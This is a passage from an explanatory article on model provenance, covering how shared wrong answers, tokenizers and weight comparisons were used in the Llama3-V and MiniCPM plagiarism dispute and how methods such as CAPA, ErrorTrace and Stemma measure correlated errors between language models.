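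A determined team could have taught a model this skill without copying. Scholars have been publishing photographs and transcriptions of the Tsinghua slips since around 2010, and the team could have assembled its own training images from them. It seems unlikely that a $500 project did so, and a model trained that way should have made different mistakes. Liu told the news agency Xinhua that "even the error examples are the same", as quoted in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. In a more cautious reply on the Chinese website Zhihu, relayed by Koolearn, he said that the two models' correct readings were basically the same and their errors were rather similar.

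Keeping the images secret made the test stronger but harder to repeat. Outsiders could not run the two models on them and had to take ModelBest's word that nobody else had them. Llama3-V was also available for less than a week. However, other people had already singled out Llama3-V because of its code, so the prior odds of a common source were high before anyone tested the models on the slips. ModelBest did not find the match by searching thousands of models for a chance resemblance to its own.

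### The reported error counts

Java Tech Enthusiast reports in *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?* that the two models gave identical answers for 87% of the 1,000 slip images in the test. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, and 182 of the errors overlapped. The article is a second-hand summary on a programming site, and at least one of its other statements is doubtful. It says that a file found in both models was not yet public when Llama3-V came out, although ModelBest had released its model by then. Anything calculated from the figures is therefore provisional.

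"Overlapping" means that both models misread the same 182 images, not that they gave the same wrong answer to all 182. The other figures fit only the first meaning, because if both models missed 182 images, both must have been right on 752, as the table shows.

| | MiniCPM right | MiniCPM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V right | 752 | 12 |
| Llama3-V wrong | 54 | 182 |

If the two models had also given the same wrong answer on all 182 images that both misread, they would have agreed on 934 images, or 93%. The reported agreement was 87%, or 870 images. Both models read 752 of those correctly, so they gave the same wrong answer on about 118 images and different wrong answers on the other 64. They therefore agreed on about 65% of the images that both misread, which fits Liu's "rather similar" better than his "the same".

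The two models shared 182 misses. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 236 × 194 ÷ 1,000, or about 46. That calculation treats every image as equally difficult, but some slips are bound to be faded, broken or written with rare characters. Any model will tend to fail on those, so even unrelated models would probably share more than 46 misses.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images were so poor that each model misread 80% of them, and the models' errors were otherwise unrelated. Both models would then misread about 128 of the poor images and about 3 of the rest, an overlap of 131. If each misread 90% of the poor images, the overlap would be about 163. In the extreme case, where exactly the same images were hardest for both models, all of MiniCPM's 194 errors would be among Llama3-V's 236. An overlap of 182 is far above the 46 expected by chance, but not far above what two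 unrelated models could produce on a test with enough bad images.

The 118 identical wrong answers are better evidence, because a bad image makes a model likely to be wrong but doesn't always determine which wrong answer it gives. There were also far more than three possible wrong answers, since Chinese has thousands of characters. However, a worn character may look so much like one common character that most readers would choose it.

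The strength of this evidence depends on how often unrelated models that could read the slips would give the same wrong answers. Suppose that two models with a common source would match on 65% of the images both missed, the rate observed here. The likelihood ratio in favour of a common source is then more than 10²⁰ if unrelated models would match on 30%, but only about 2.5 if they would match on 60%, the rate Kim and colleagues measured on four-option questions. Both results assume that the images are independent, but several images of the same character would not be.

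An investigator therefore needs a comparison with unrelated models. Java Tech Enthusiast says that the 87% agreement was far higher than for any other pair tested but does not give the other pairs' rates. The other models probably could not read the script at all. If so, their low agreement confirms that the skill was rare, but it doesn't show how often two models that can read the script would make the same mistakes.

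ModelBest could have measured this by training a second model from scratch on the same labelled slips. If that model shared 118 wrong answers with MiniCPM, Llama3-V's matches would show only that it had been trained on the same images, perhaps through a leak. If it shared far fewer, Llama3-V's matches would suggest that it had copied MiniCPM's weights or been trained on MiniCPM's answers.

The counts also bear on which model came first. Llama3-V repeats 94% of MiniCPM's errors and adds 54 of its own, which is close to Maas's rule for a descendant. MiniCPM has only 12 errors that Llama3-V lacks. A slightly damaged copy of MiniCPM would show this pattern, because random damage to a model's weights usually turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. But the pattern would be the same if MiniCPM were an improved version of Llama3-V, so the counts alone can't rule that out. ModelBest's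 months of work on the slips are better evidence of which model came first.

### What the code and weights added

The code showed that someone had copied the original model's design. The files that defined the two models matched line by line except for variable names, according to Java Tech Enthusiast, and the configuration files, which record settings such as how a model divides up an image, were nearly identical. A programmer who copies such files can train new weights for the design, and the resulting model need not share any of the original's errors. The matching code therefore made it more likely that someone had also copied the weights, but did not show that they had.

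The tokenizer file did undermine Aljadery's defence. A tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces for a language model to process, and Aljadery admitted reusing one from an earlier MiniCPM model. But TechNode reports that Llama3-V's tokenizer contained special symbols newly defined for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which cannot have come from the earlier model. Schulze's reprint of the *Opus Palatinum* was exposed in a similar way.

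Testers also ran Llama3-V's weights with MiniCPM's code. This adds little evidence that the weights were copied, because any weights trained for the same architecture would work with that code.

Comparing the weights directly is more informative. Two models with the same design have weights in corresponding places, so an investigator can subtract one set from the other. *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights* (TomoshibiAkira, 2024) contains a short program that does this for each block of weights. According to a comment in the program, the blocks have the same names in both models. The program prints each block's average difference, the spread of the differences, and the average size of the weights, which is needed to judge whether a difference is large. TomoshibiAkira posted the program without its results.

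*Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, by IT Services Circle, reports second-hand that the differences between the two models' weights followed a bell curve centred close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. Adding a small random number to each of MiniCPM's weights would produce this pattern.

Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only slightly, so two teams that started separately from Llama 3 could end up with similar weights throughout the language part of their models without copying. The most revealing part to compare is the resampler, which condenses an image into a form the language model can use. Neither team could have inherited it from Llama 3, and two resamplers trained separately from random starting points would have unrelated weights, so a close match there would be nearly conclusive evidence of copying. The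 single figure from IT Services Circle covers the whole model, so it doesn't show how closely the resamplers match.

Testers also ran an experiment much like Gingerich's recalculation of Stoeffler's ephemeris. They added a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights and obtained a model that behaved almost indistinguishably from Llama3-V, Java Tech Enthusiast reports. Such noise could also explain why the two models gave different answers to about 130 of the 1,000 images, since an exact copy run in the same way should have given the same answers. The summary does not say how the testers measured the similarity.

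Each kind of evidence thus rules out a different innocent explanation. The tokenizer contradicts the claim that Llama3-V borrowed only from an earlier project. The slips make it very hard to believe that the team trained its own model on public data. Only the weights can rule out the remaining explanations, a leak of the images or distillation from MiniCPM's answers, and the reports of what the weights showed are second-hand. Copying the weights would not have been illegal in itself. Plagiarism Today notes that MiniCPM's licence allowed anyone to reuse the model with proper attribution, so the offence was the lack of acknowledgement, as with the Chinese logarithms.

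### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute in July 2025 shows how much harder it is to tell whether one model was derived from another without shared errors or matching designs. An anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged on GitHub that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The two models have different designs, so nobody could subtract one set of weights from the other. HonestAGI instead measured how widely the weights varied in certain parts of each layer and compared how that spread changed from the first layer to the last. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation. It said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences where it had used open-source code.

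Critics objected that HonestAGI had not shown how similar unrelated models are by this measure. Pangu's developers applied it to other pairs, including models from Baichuan, another Chinese company, and reported correlations above 0.8 where nobody had alleged copying. Models of similar design may develop similar patterns because their developers use similar training methods. The correlation of 0.927 is higher than those, but a handful of comparisons is too few to show how rarely an unrelated pair would reach it. The measure is also less specific than a misread character, because each figure summarises millions of weights and very different sets of weights can have the same spread.

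## How often unrelated models give the same wrong answer

In the disputes over Llama3-V and Pangu, nobody had a good measure of how alike unrelated models usually are. Researchers have measured this for ordinary multiple-choice questions, using hundreds of models. Models from rival companies often give the same wrong answer, so a match that looks suspicious by itself may be normal.

### Agreement among 350 models

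Kim and colleagues used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, which list many models' scores on the same benchmark. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, supplied 71 models' answers to four-option questions. For the third dataset, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10.

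On the leaderboards, wrong-answer agreement was measured only over the items that both models missed. If two models both miss 1,000 items and give the same wrong answer to 600 of them, their agreement is 60%.

Kim and colleagues calculated the chance rate of agreement by assuming that a model that misses an item is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. This rate is one in three on Helm and 12.7% on Hugging Face, where items have between three and ten options. Actual agreement averaged 60% on Helm and 42.3% on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face average is lower but further above chance, at more than three times the expected rate. All the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs agreed more often than expected by chance.

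These averages include some models that are known to be related. On Helm, a version of Meta's Llama that accepts images gave the same wrong answer as the text-only Llama it was built on for 97% of the items both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87% of the items both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. These two models had about 3,100 missed items in common, or about 22% of the benchmark, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of them. Even if tempting options made unrelated models match 90% of the time, such a pair would differ on about 310 items. One model could be a lightly modified version of the other, or the leaderboard could have recorded one model's answers under both names, but the answers alone do not show which.

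### What predicts a match

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. It estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to the pair's agreement rate when the other characteristics stay the same. The main results for the two leaderboards are below. A standard deviation measures how widely the models' accuracies vary.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
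| Unrelated pair of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Each model that is one standard deviation more accurate | about +1.3 points | about +5.5 points |
| Further addition if both are | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |
| Share of the variation explained | 34% | 61% |

On Helm, how often two models give the same wrong answer depends far more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. The regression predicts that two models from different companies will give the same answer on 74% of the questions they both get wrong if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and on 52% if both are one standard deviation below. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

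The Hugging Face results are less clear-cut. Sharing both a company and an architecture adds 14 points, while high accuracy in both models adds only five. A strong model and a weak one agree slightly less often than two weak ones (about 38% against 39%). Agreement on that leaderboard seems to depend on how similar two models are in accuracy as well as on how accurate they are.

The estimates are probably less precise than their standard errors suggest. The Helm regression treats 2,485 pairs as separate observations, but they come from only 71 models, and one unusual model affects 70 pairs.

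For the résumés, Kim and colleagues rated 450 résumé-job pairs themselves and counted the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was not clearly different for models from the same company. This is weaker evidence than the leaderboard results, because the calculation subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings. If the human was too harsh on an applicant, both models appear too generous.

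### When one model marks another

Shared errors distort the results when one model marks another's answers, now a common way to save human effort. Kim and colleagues tested this on the leaderboards by using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that produced it, particularly those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

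To see why, suppose a judge and a weaker model each answer 1,000 items. Both are right on 450, only the judge is right on 350, only the weaker model is right on 50, and both are wrong on 150. The weaker model's true accuracy is 50%. The judge wrongly rejects the 50 answers that only the weaker model got right, but accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. If the two models give the same wrong answer on a third of the items both get wrong, the judge also accepts 50 wrong answers, so the errors cancel out and it still scores the weaker model at 50%. If they match on 60% of those items, the score rises to 54%. At 97%, the rate for the two Llama models, it is almost 60%.

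Shared errors also matter when several organisations use different models to make similar decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same kind of job and then interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview, compared with about one in 300 if the employers had ranked them at random.

### Why models from different companies share errors

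One cause is that models can strongly favour particular wrong options. Bradley asked OpenAI's GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages and with the options shuffled. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. It still strongly favoured certain options when Bradley also left out the question and just asked it to pick an answer.

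Tempting wrong options could also explain why accurate models choose the same wrong answer more often. A weak model may choose any of the three wrong options, but a stronger one can often rule out two of them, leaving only the one closest to correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, although accurate models may prefer those closer to correct.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the agreement this could explain. Garg also co-wrote the earlier study. They used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to every answer option separately, so it could also capture how tempting each wrong option was. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This does not settle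 why the models agree, because the method estimates how tempting an option is from the models' own answers. An option may look tempting because the question is badly worded, or because every model was trained on the same mistaken web page.

Models can also give the same wrong answer because they favor the same option letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time. Two models with that habit would often give the same wrong answer without sharing a false belief. Ali asked 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the correct answer to a different letter each time. Apart from overall skill, the largest shared pattern in the models' right and wrong answers depended on the correct answer's letter rather than on the question. When Ali gave a model credit only for questions it got right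 in all four positions, a weak pattern remained, which depended largely on Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of closely related models. Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, so the experiment does not show how much letter preferences contribute to identical wrong answers.

Some answers recorded as shared errors are actually correct. In Bradley's comparison of 37 models on a harder version of the same benchmark, at least 36 models gave the same answer, marked wrong, to each of seven questions. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases make up a larger share of recorded errors as models improve. If the key is wrong on three items in every hundred, those three are a small part of the errors recorded for a model marked wrong on 40, but half of those for a model marked wrong on six. Two good models will usually agree on these items because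 both give the correct answer.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172. Fukui favors shared training data as the explanation. But models that all get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, so the direction of their errors is more informative than their agreement. On these 172 questions, the models wrongly said yes 3.9 times as often as they wrongly said no, and 43.6% of the errors concerned whether people had used a script for religion. Training on the same web text could have caused this pattern, but so could a shared tendency to say yes to anything that sounds plausible.

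Questions without answer options are a better test of whether tempting options fully explain shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 models that made rough numerical estimates without being given options. The models tended to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation. Shared training data could explain these results, and so could a natural but misleading way of making the estimates.

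Undisclosed distillation is harder to rule out. If a company secretly distilled its model from a rival's, the two models would look unrelated in Kim and colleagues' data. Their regression includes which company made each model, but on Helm it omits architecture and training details because many developers keep these secret.

Models may also converge on the same wrong answers just because they improve. As they learn more of the same facts and methods, the questions they still miss may be the ones where a sound approach goes wrong at the same step. Prony's human computers made identical mistakes for a similar reason.

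Kim and colleagues' study shows that a shared company, architecture or level of accuracy cannot account for all the agreement, since the regression's baseline rate is high even for unrelated pairs. The effect of accuracy also remains after controlling for company and, where known, architecture. But the study cannot separate the other explanations, because all of them would lead accurate models from different companies to share errors. Strong models rule out the implausible options, may have absorbed more of the same web text, and may owe some of their accuracy to training on another strong model's answers. Distinguishing these causes would require information about each model's training data, or experiments that change one cause at a time.

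### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Kim and colleagues dealt with accuracy by ignoring every item that either model got right. Goel and colleagues instead count all agreement and subtract what the models' accuracy predicts. They call the result Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. If the two models answer correctly with probabilities *a* and *b*, and each item has *k* options, then

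expected agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two pairs of models each agree on 90% of four-option items. Counting agreements alone would rate the pairs as equally similar. If both models in the first pair are 90% accurate, their expected agreement is 81.3% and their CAPA is 0.46. If both models in the second pair are 50% accurate, their expected agreement is 33.3% and their CAPA is 0.85.

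CAPA can also use the probability a model gives each option instead of just its final choice. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. A plain count records complete disagreement, although their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA calculates how often the models would agree if each chose at random according to its probabilities, which is about half the time.

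Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models. Comparing only across developers was meant to keep distillation or further training of the same model from affecting the result, but it does not rule out distillation from a rival's model. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. That is compatible with Jo and colleagues' result, because a question of average difficulty can have one very tempting wrong option.

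In a more realistic test of models as judges, nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models gave a much smaller Qwen model a score of 71% and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. With accuracy held constant, every judge still tended to favour models whose CAPA with it was higher. Excluding a judge from its own ranking therefore does not make the ranking neutral.

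Like Kim and colleagues' chance rate, CAPA assumes that models choose evenly among the wrong options. A positive CAPA may therefore mean only that some of the benchmark's wrong options are more tempting than others.

### A chance rate taken from other models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how tempting the wrong answers are from what other models choose. They tested 38 models, including some from 2026, on ten families of benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times, so any two models have up to 25 pairs of answers per question.

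Their wrong-answer agreement is

(pairs of answers that are wrong and identical) / (pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong)

Unlike Kim and colleagues' measure, this one also counts items that only one model misses. When Kim and colleagues recalculated their Helm results with those items in the denominator, the predicted agreement between two unrelated models of average accuracy fell from 60% to 24%.

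Tieman and Markou chose their denominator to test whether a second model would expose the first one's mistakes, and it is less suitable for detecting copies. Suppose a model misses 10 questions out of 100, and a damaged copy repeats all 10 wrong answers but also misses 40 other questions. The agreement is only 10 out of the 50 questions that at least one model missed, or 20%, whereas on Kim and colleagues' measure it is 100%.

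To find the chance rate for a pair, Tieman and Markou set the two models aside and look at the wrong answers of the other 36. For each question, they calculate the probability that two of these answers, picked at random, are the same. Suppose ten models get a question wrong, seven answering B, two C and one D. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten answers. In 21 of them both are B, and in one both are C, so the probability is 22/45, or 49%. An even spread over three wrong options would give 33%.

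They average this probability over the questions that both models in the pair got wrong at least once. If the average is *h*, and the two models are wrong on shares *p* and *q* of their answers, then

expected agreement = *h* × *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

The fraction is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors fall independently. The corrected value has the same form as CAPA:

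corrected agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions once. One misses 30 and the other misses 20, including 14 that both miss. They give the same wrong answer to 12 of those 14. At least one model is wrong on 36 questions, so the observed agreement is 12/36, or 33.3%. If their errors were independent, we would expect both models to miss 6% of the questions and at least one to miss 44%. If *h*, the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, is 0.5, the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.06/0.44, or 6.8%. The corrected value is (0.333 − 0.068)/(1 − 0.068), or about 0.28.

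The corrected value can be positive even when two models do not choose the same wrong answers unusually often. The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to miss every question, in which case these two would both have missed only six. They may have both missed 14 because some questions were harder than others. If they had given the same wrong answer to only seven of those 14, exactly the rate predicted from the other models, the corrected value would still be about 0.14.

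Tieman and Markou therefore also split the measure into how often both models fail and how often they give the same wrong answer when they do. The second part is more useful as evidence of copying. In the example, it is 12/14, or 86%, compared with an expected 50%.

In their data from benchmarks with fixed options, two models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if all wrong options were equally attractive. CAPA therefore gave higher values than their corrected measure, although the two ranked the pairs in almost the same order. The difference matters little for finding the most similar pairs in a large group, but much more in a dispute over whether one pair agrees more than unrelated models would.

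### Similar writing and similar mistakes

Tieman and Markou used the corrected measure to test whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared the models' answers with a file compressor, because texts with similar phrasing and structure take up less space when compressed together. To remove the effects of length and of the particular characters used, they repeated the comparison with the contents of each answer shuffled and adjusted the original result accordingly.

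Pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers. After adjusting for accuracy and for differences in what the answers meant, the average correlation across the ten benchmark families was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative in all ten families but modest, leaving about 95% of the remaining variation in the pairs' rankings unexplained. It shrank to −0.106 with a different measure of meaning, and to −0.070, no longer clearly different from zero, with a different compressor.

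This result is weak evidence of descent. Two models may write alike because one learned from the other, because both learned from similar text, or because their developers gave them similar instructions. Tieman and Markou suggest that models have converged through shared data, similar designs and perhaps distillation, but present this as an intuition. An average over 703 pairs cannot show whether any particular pair has a common source. Even the 20% of pairs whose writing differed most had an average corrected agreement of 0.086, which could reflect shared sources or just questions that both models found hard.

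### When the comparison models share a source too

A chance rate taken from other models will be too high if those models share the source the investigator is looking for. In the example with ten wrong answers, suppose that each came from a different model, and that six of the seven models that answered B were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint as the suspected pair. Without those six, the remaining wrong answers are one B, two Cs and one D, and the probability that two picked at random match falls from 49% to 17%. Including the six would make an inherited error look like one that unrelated models often share.

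Jo and colleagues showed this effect with real models. When they estimated the difficulty of the Helm questions from OpenAI's models alone, those models did not appear to share errors beyond chance, because the method treated their common mistakes as signs that the questions were hard. The similarities between OpenAI's models became visible as the researchers added models from other companies. Likewise, 40 simple programs of one type that predicted people's incomes seemed independent until the researchers added programs of other types and some artificial ones that made errors at random.

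Adding more varied models to the comparison group helps only if such models exist. If every available model has learned the same falsehood from the web, the comparison group will repeat it as often as the suspected pair does. This makes shared web data harder to detect, but it helps when testing whether one model was distilled from another, because errors that both models learned from the web are not mistaken for signs of distillation.

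A more elaborate calculation cannot remove this problem. Jo and colleagues proved that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question characteristics would make the models appear independent. An investigator therefore has to decide which similarities to treat as ordinary before calculating the chance rate, and choose comparison models unlikely to share the suspected source. Models known to be related are easy to leave out, but one whose developer has concealed its origins may remain.

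## Testing descent with rare wrong answers

A provenance test is used to determine whether one model, the suspect, descends from another, the source. Ordinary benchmark questions work poorly for this because unrelated models often give the same wrong answers to them. But an investigator who can study the source in advance can select the questions to which it gives unusual wrong answers, and test the suspect on only those.

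Suppose a descendant repeats 90% of the source's wrong answers. Each match multiplies the odds of descent by 1.5 if an unrelated model repeats 60% of those answers, but by 9 if it repeats only 10%. Two matches at the 10% rate are therefore stronger evidence than ten at the 60% rate.

### Family trees from unfinished sentences

An early method, *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024), compared models' replies without using their mistakes, by adapting a technique that geneticists use to compare populations. It treated each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and each possible continuation of the prompt as a variant of that gene. The prompts were lines of mathematics or computer code, cut off partway through. Each model completed each of 128 prompts 32 times, and the study compared only the first four characters of the replies because models divide words into tokens differently.

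Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be how often two models give a particular continuation of a particular prompt. Then

similarity = Σ *P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ *P*₁² × Σ *P*₂²)

where each sum covers every prompt and every continuation. The value is 1 if the models give all the continuations equally often, and 0 if they never give the same one. A standard algorithm from biology then turns the similarities into a tree. The prompts have to be ones that models complete differently. Every model finishes "May the force be with" in the same way, so that prompt reveals nothing about descent.

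The mathematical prompts produced the correct tree for five models from the Mistral family, whose ancestry was public. The code prompts produced the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. Yax and colleagues also built trees for 111 open and 45 closed models. Most known families appeared as clusters, but the OPT and Pythia models were mixed with some of the Falcon models. Yax and colleagues point out that developers had trained several of these on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The trees also put every model at the tip of a branch, although some were ancestors of others. Biologists can usually assume that a common ancestor is extinct, but Mistral 7B was still available and appeared in the same tree as its descendants.

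Models that continue text similarly do not necessarily make similar mistakes. Tieman and Markou calculated PhyloLM distances for 30 of their models. After they accounted for their own measure of how differently the models wrote, the distances did not help predict which pairs shared wrong answers.

More recent methods of this kind use even shorter replies. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give particular one-token answers. Assigning each of 163 models to the family of its nearest neighbour gave the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

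A nearest neighbour is still weak evidence about a particular pair, since every model has one even if its real ancestor is missing from the comparison. For example, the company Writer has not named a base model for its model Palmyra X5. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match, but cautions that this does not prove descent. Writer also bills users for 243 input tokens when they ask Palmyra X5 a one-line question, so hidden instructions may be affecting its answers.

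### Errors that mark a family

*ErrorTrace* (Zang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) maps the "error space" of each model family, the pattern of errors typical of its members, and uses these maps to trace a suspect model to a family. The method requires only the model's answers, not its weights.

On 27 base models that were not in its training set, ErrorTrace had an accuracy of 0.8518 (23 models), which was 0.2593 (seven models) higher than the method it was compared with. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 67% to 94%. ErrorTrace also traced 34 models that people had fine-tuned, pruned (by removing some of the weights) or merged (by combining the weights of several models).

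Tracing a model to a family doesn't show that it inherited another model's weights, because developers usually train base models from scratch, even within a family. When ErrorTrace correctly traces an unfamiliar base model to its family, the errors it uses probably come from the developer's training data and methods. For a fine-tuned or pruned model, they may also come from inherited weights.

Asking about obscure facts without offering any options also makes shared errors more informative. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compiles 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, including questions about the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. If two models know only that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, and guess evenly among those years, they would agree about once in 500 questions, compared with once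 in three when both miss a four-option question. Real guesses are uneven because some periods produced far more universities than others, but chance agreement should still be much rarer than on a multiple-choice test.

Li reports that agreement on these wrong answers distinguishes three kinds of pair: models that share weights, models that differ in their later stages of training, and models that a developer has retrained from scratch. The comparison also works on closed models because it uses only their written answers.

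### How Stemma chooses its questions

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions but selects them strictly. The method takes its name from the family tree that editors draw for manuscripts. It assumes the investigator can read the probability the source gives each option, as the source's owner could, but can only send text to the suspect and read its replies.

Zhang and colleagues start with 3,000 questions from Massive Multitask Language Understanding and ask the source each one four times, rotating the options so that every answer appears once under each letter. If the options are iron, copper, zinc and tin, a model whose answer depends only on the metals will choose the same one all four times, while a model that always answers "A" will choose each metal once. They keep a question only if the source chooses the same option at least three times out of four.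 This removes errors caused by the kind of letter preference that Ali found.

They then drop every question on which the source's answer matches the answer key, since unrelated models often give correct answers too.

The source must also be confident in its mistake. Zhang and colleagues measure confidence as the log probability of the chosen wrong option minus that of the best alternative. If the source gives zinc a probability of 90% and tin 5%, the difference is about 2.9. If it gives them 41% and 40%, the difference is only 0.02, and a little further training could easily change the answer. The researchers average this difference over the four rotations and drop the question if the average is negative.

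Finally, the mistake must be unusual. Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to a background model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which has no known connection with any model in the test. If it chooses the source's wrong answer in two or more of the four rotations, they drop the question. They rank the remaining questions by

score = confidence − 0.5 × how often the background model gives the same wrong answer

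after putting both quantities on a common scale and limiting the effect of extreme confidence. The 40 questions with the highest scores become the source's fingerprint.

The suspect answers these 40 questions in all four rotations, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's. A suspect that always chose the same letter would score exactly 25%. An unreadable reply counts as a mismatch, so a descendant that rambled without choosing an option could look unrelated. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues first test six prompt wordings on 100 other questions. They reject any wording that makes the model give one letter more than 70% of the time and, of the rest, use the one that produces the most readable answers.

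A single background model is a crude test of whether a mistake is unusual. If 60% of unrelated models would consistently choose a particular wrong option, there is a 40% chance that the one background model will not. Tieman and Markou estimated their chance rate from 36 models. But when Zhang and colleagues pooled the answers of three background models, Stemma found only two more of the 98 related pairs in their main test.

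The table shows the effect of the selection for one source, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The related suspect is the version that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions, and the unrelated one is Qwen3-1.7B. Each count is the number of questions, out of 40, on which a suspect's preferred option matched the source's.

| | 40 random questions | 40 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Related model | 32 | 39 |
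| Unrelated model | 21 | 10 |

Many of the matches on the random questions are probably correct answers that all three models knew. If we take the rates at face value, a match favours descent by a factor of about 1.5 on a random question and 3.9 on a selected one. Mismatches are more informative, favouring independence by a factor of 2.4 on a random question and 30 on a selected one, where the related model almost never departs from the source.

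The unrelated model is a fairly demanding comparison in one respect, since it comes from the same company and may have learned from much of the same data. But it is also much smaller than the source and might make different mistakes for that reason alone. These rates include questions that the suspect answered correctly, so they can't be compared directly with the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured.

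### The main test

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 models in seven groups of eight. Each group contained a base model, its instruction-tuned version and six other variants. Other developers had made most of these variants by fine-tuning, merging, storing the weights less precisely, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The two main models in each group served as sources, and they compared each of these 14 with all 55 other models. Of the resulting 770 pairs, 98 were related because both models came from the same group.

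The usual summary of such a test is the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of related pairs found against the share of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged, as the score needed for a positive result falls. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair will score higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every related pair scores higher than every unrelated pair. Stemma's AUC was 0.967.

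That average includes thresholds so low that nobody would use them to accuse a developer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Stemma's results when at most 1% of unrelated pairs test positive. It found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%).

They also measured how much each stage of the selection contributed, using 40 questions each time.

| Questions put to the suspect | AUC | Related pairs found at a 1% false-positive rate |
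|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Random choice of those the source gets wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Random choice of those that also pass the other filters | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| The 40 with the highest scores | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Restricting the test to the source's mistakes triples the number of related pairs found, and choosing the right mistakes then doubles that number. Using more questions makes little difference, and performance stops improving noticeably at about 40, perhaps because the extra questions come from lower in the ranking.

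The source of the questions matters more. With questions from two common-sense reasoning benchmarks, Stemma found only 71% and 58% of the related pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions work better because their answers are more clear-cut. A mistake on a vague question may come from a reasonable reading that many models share.

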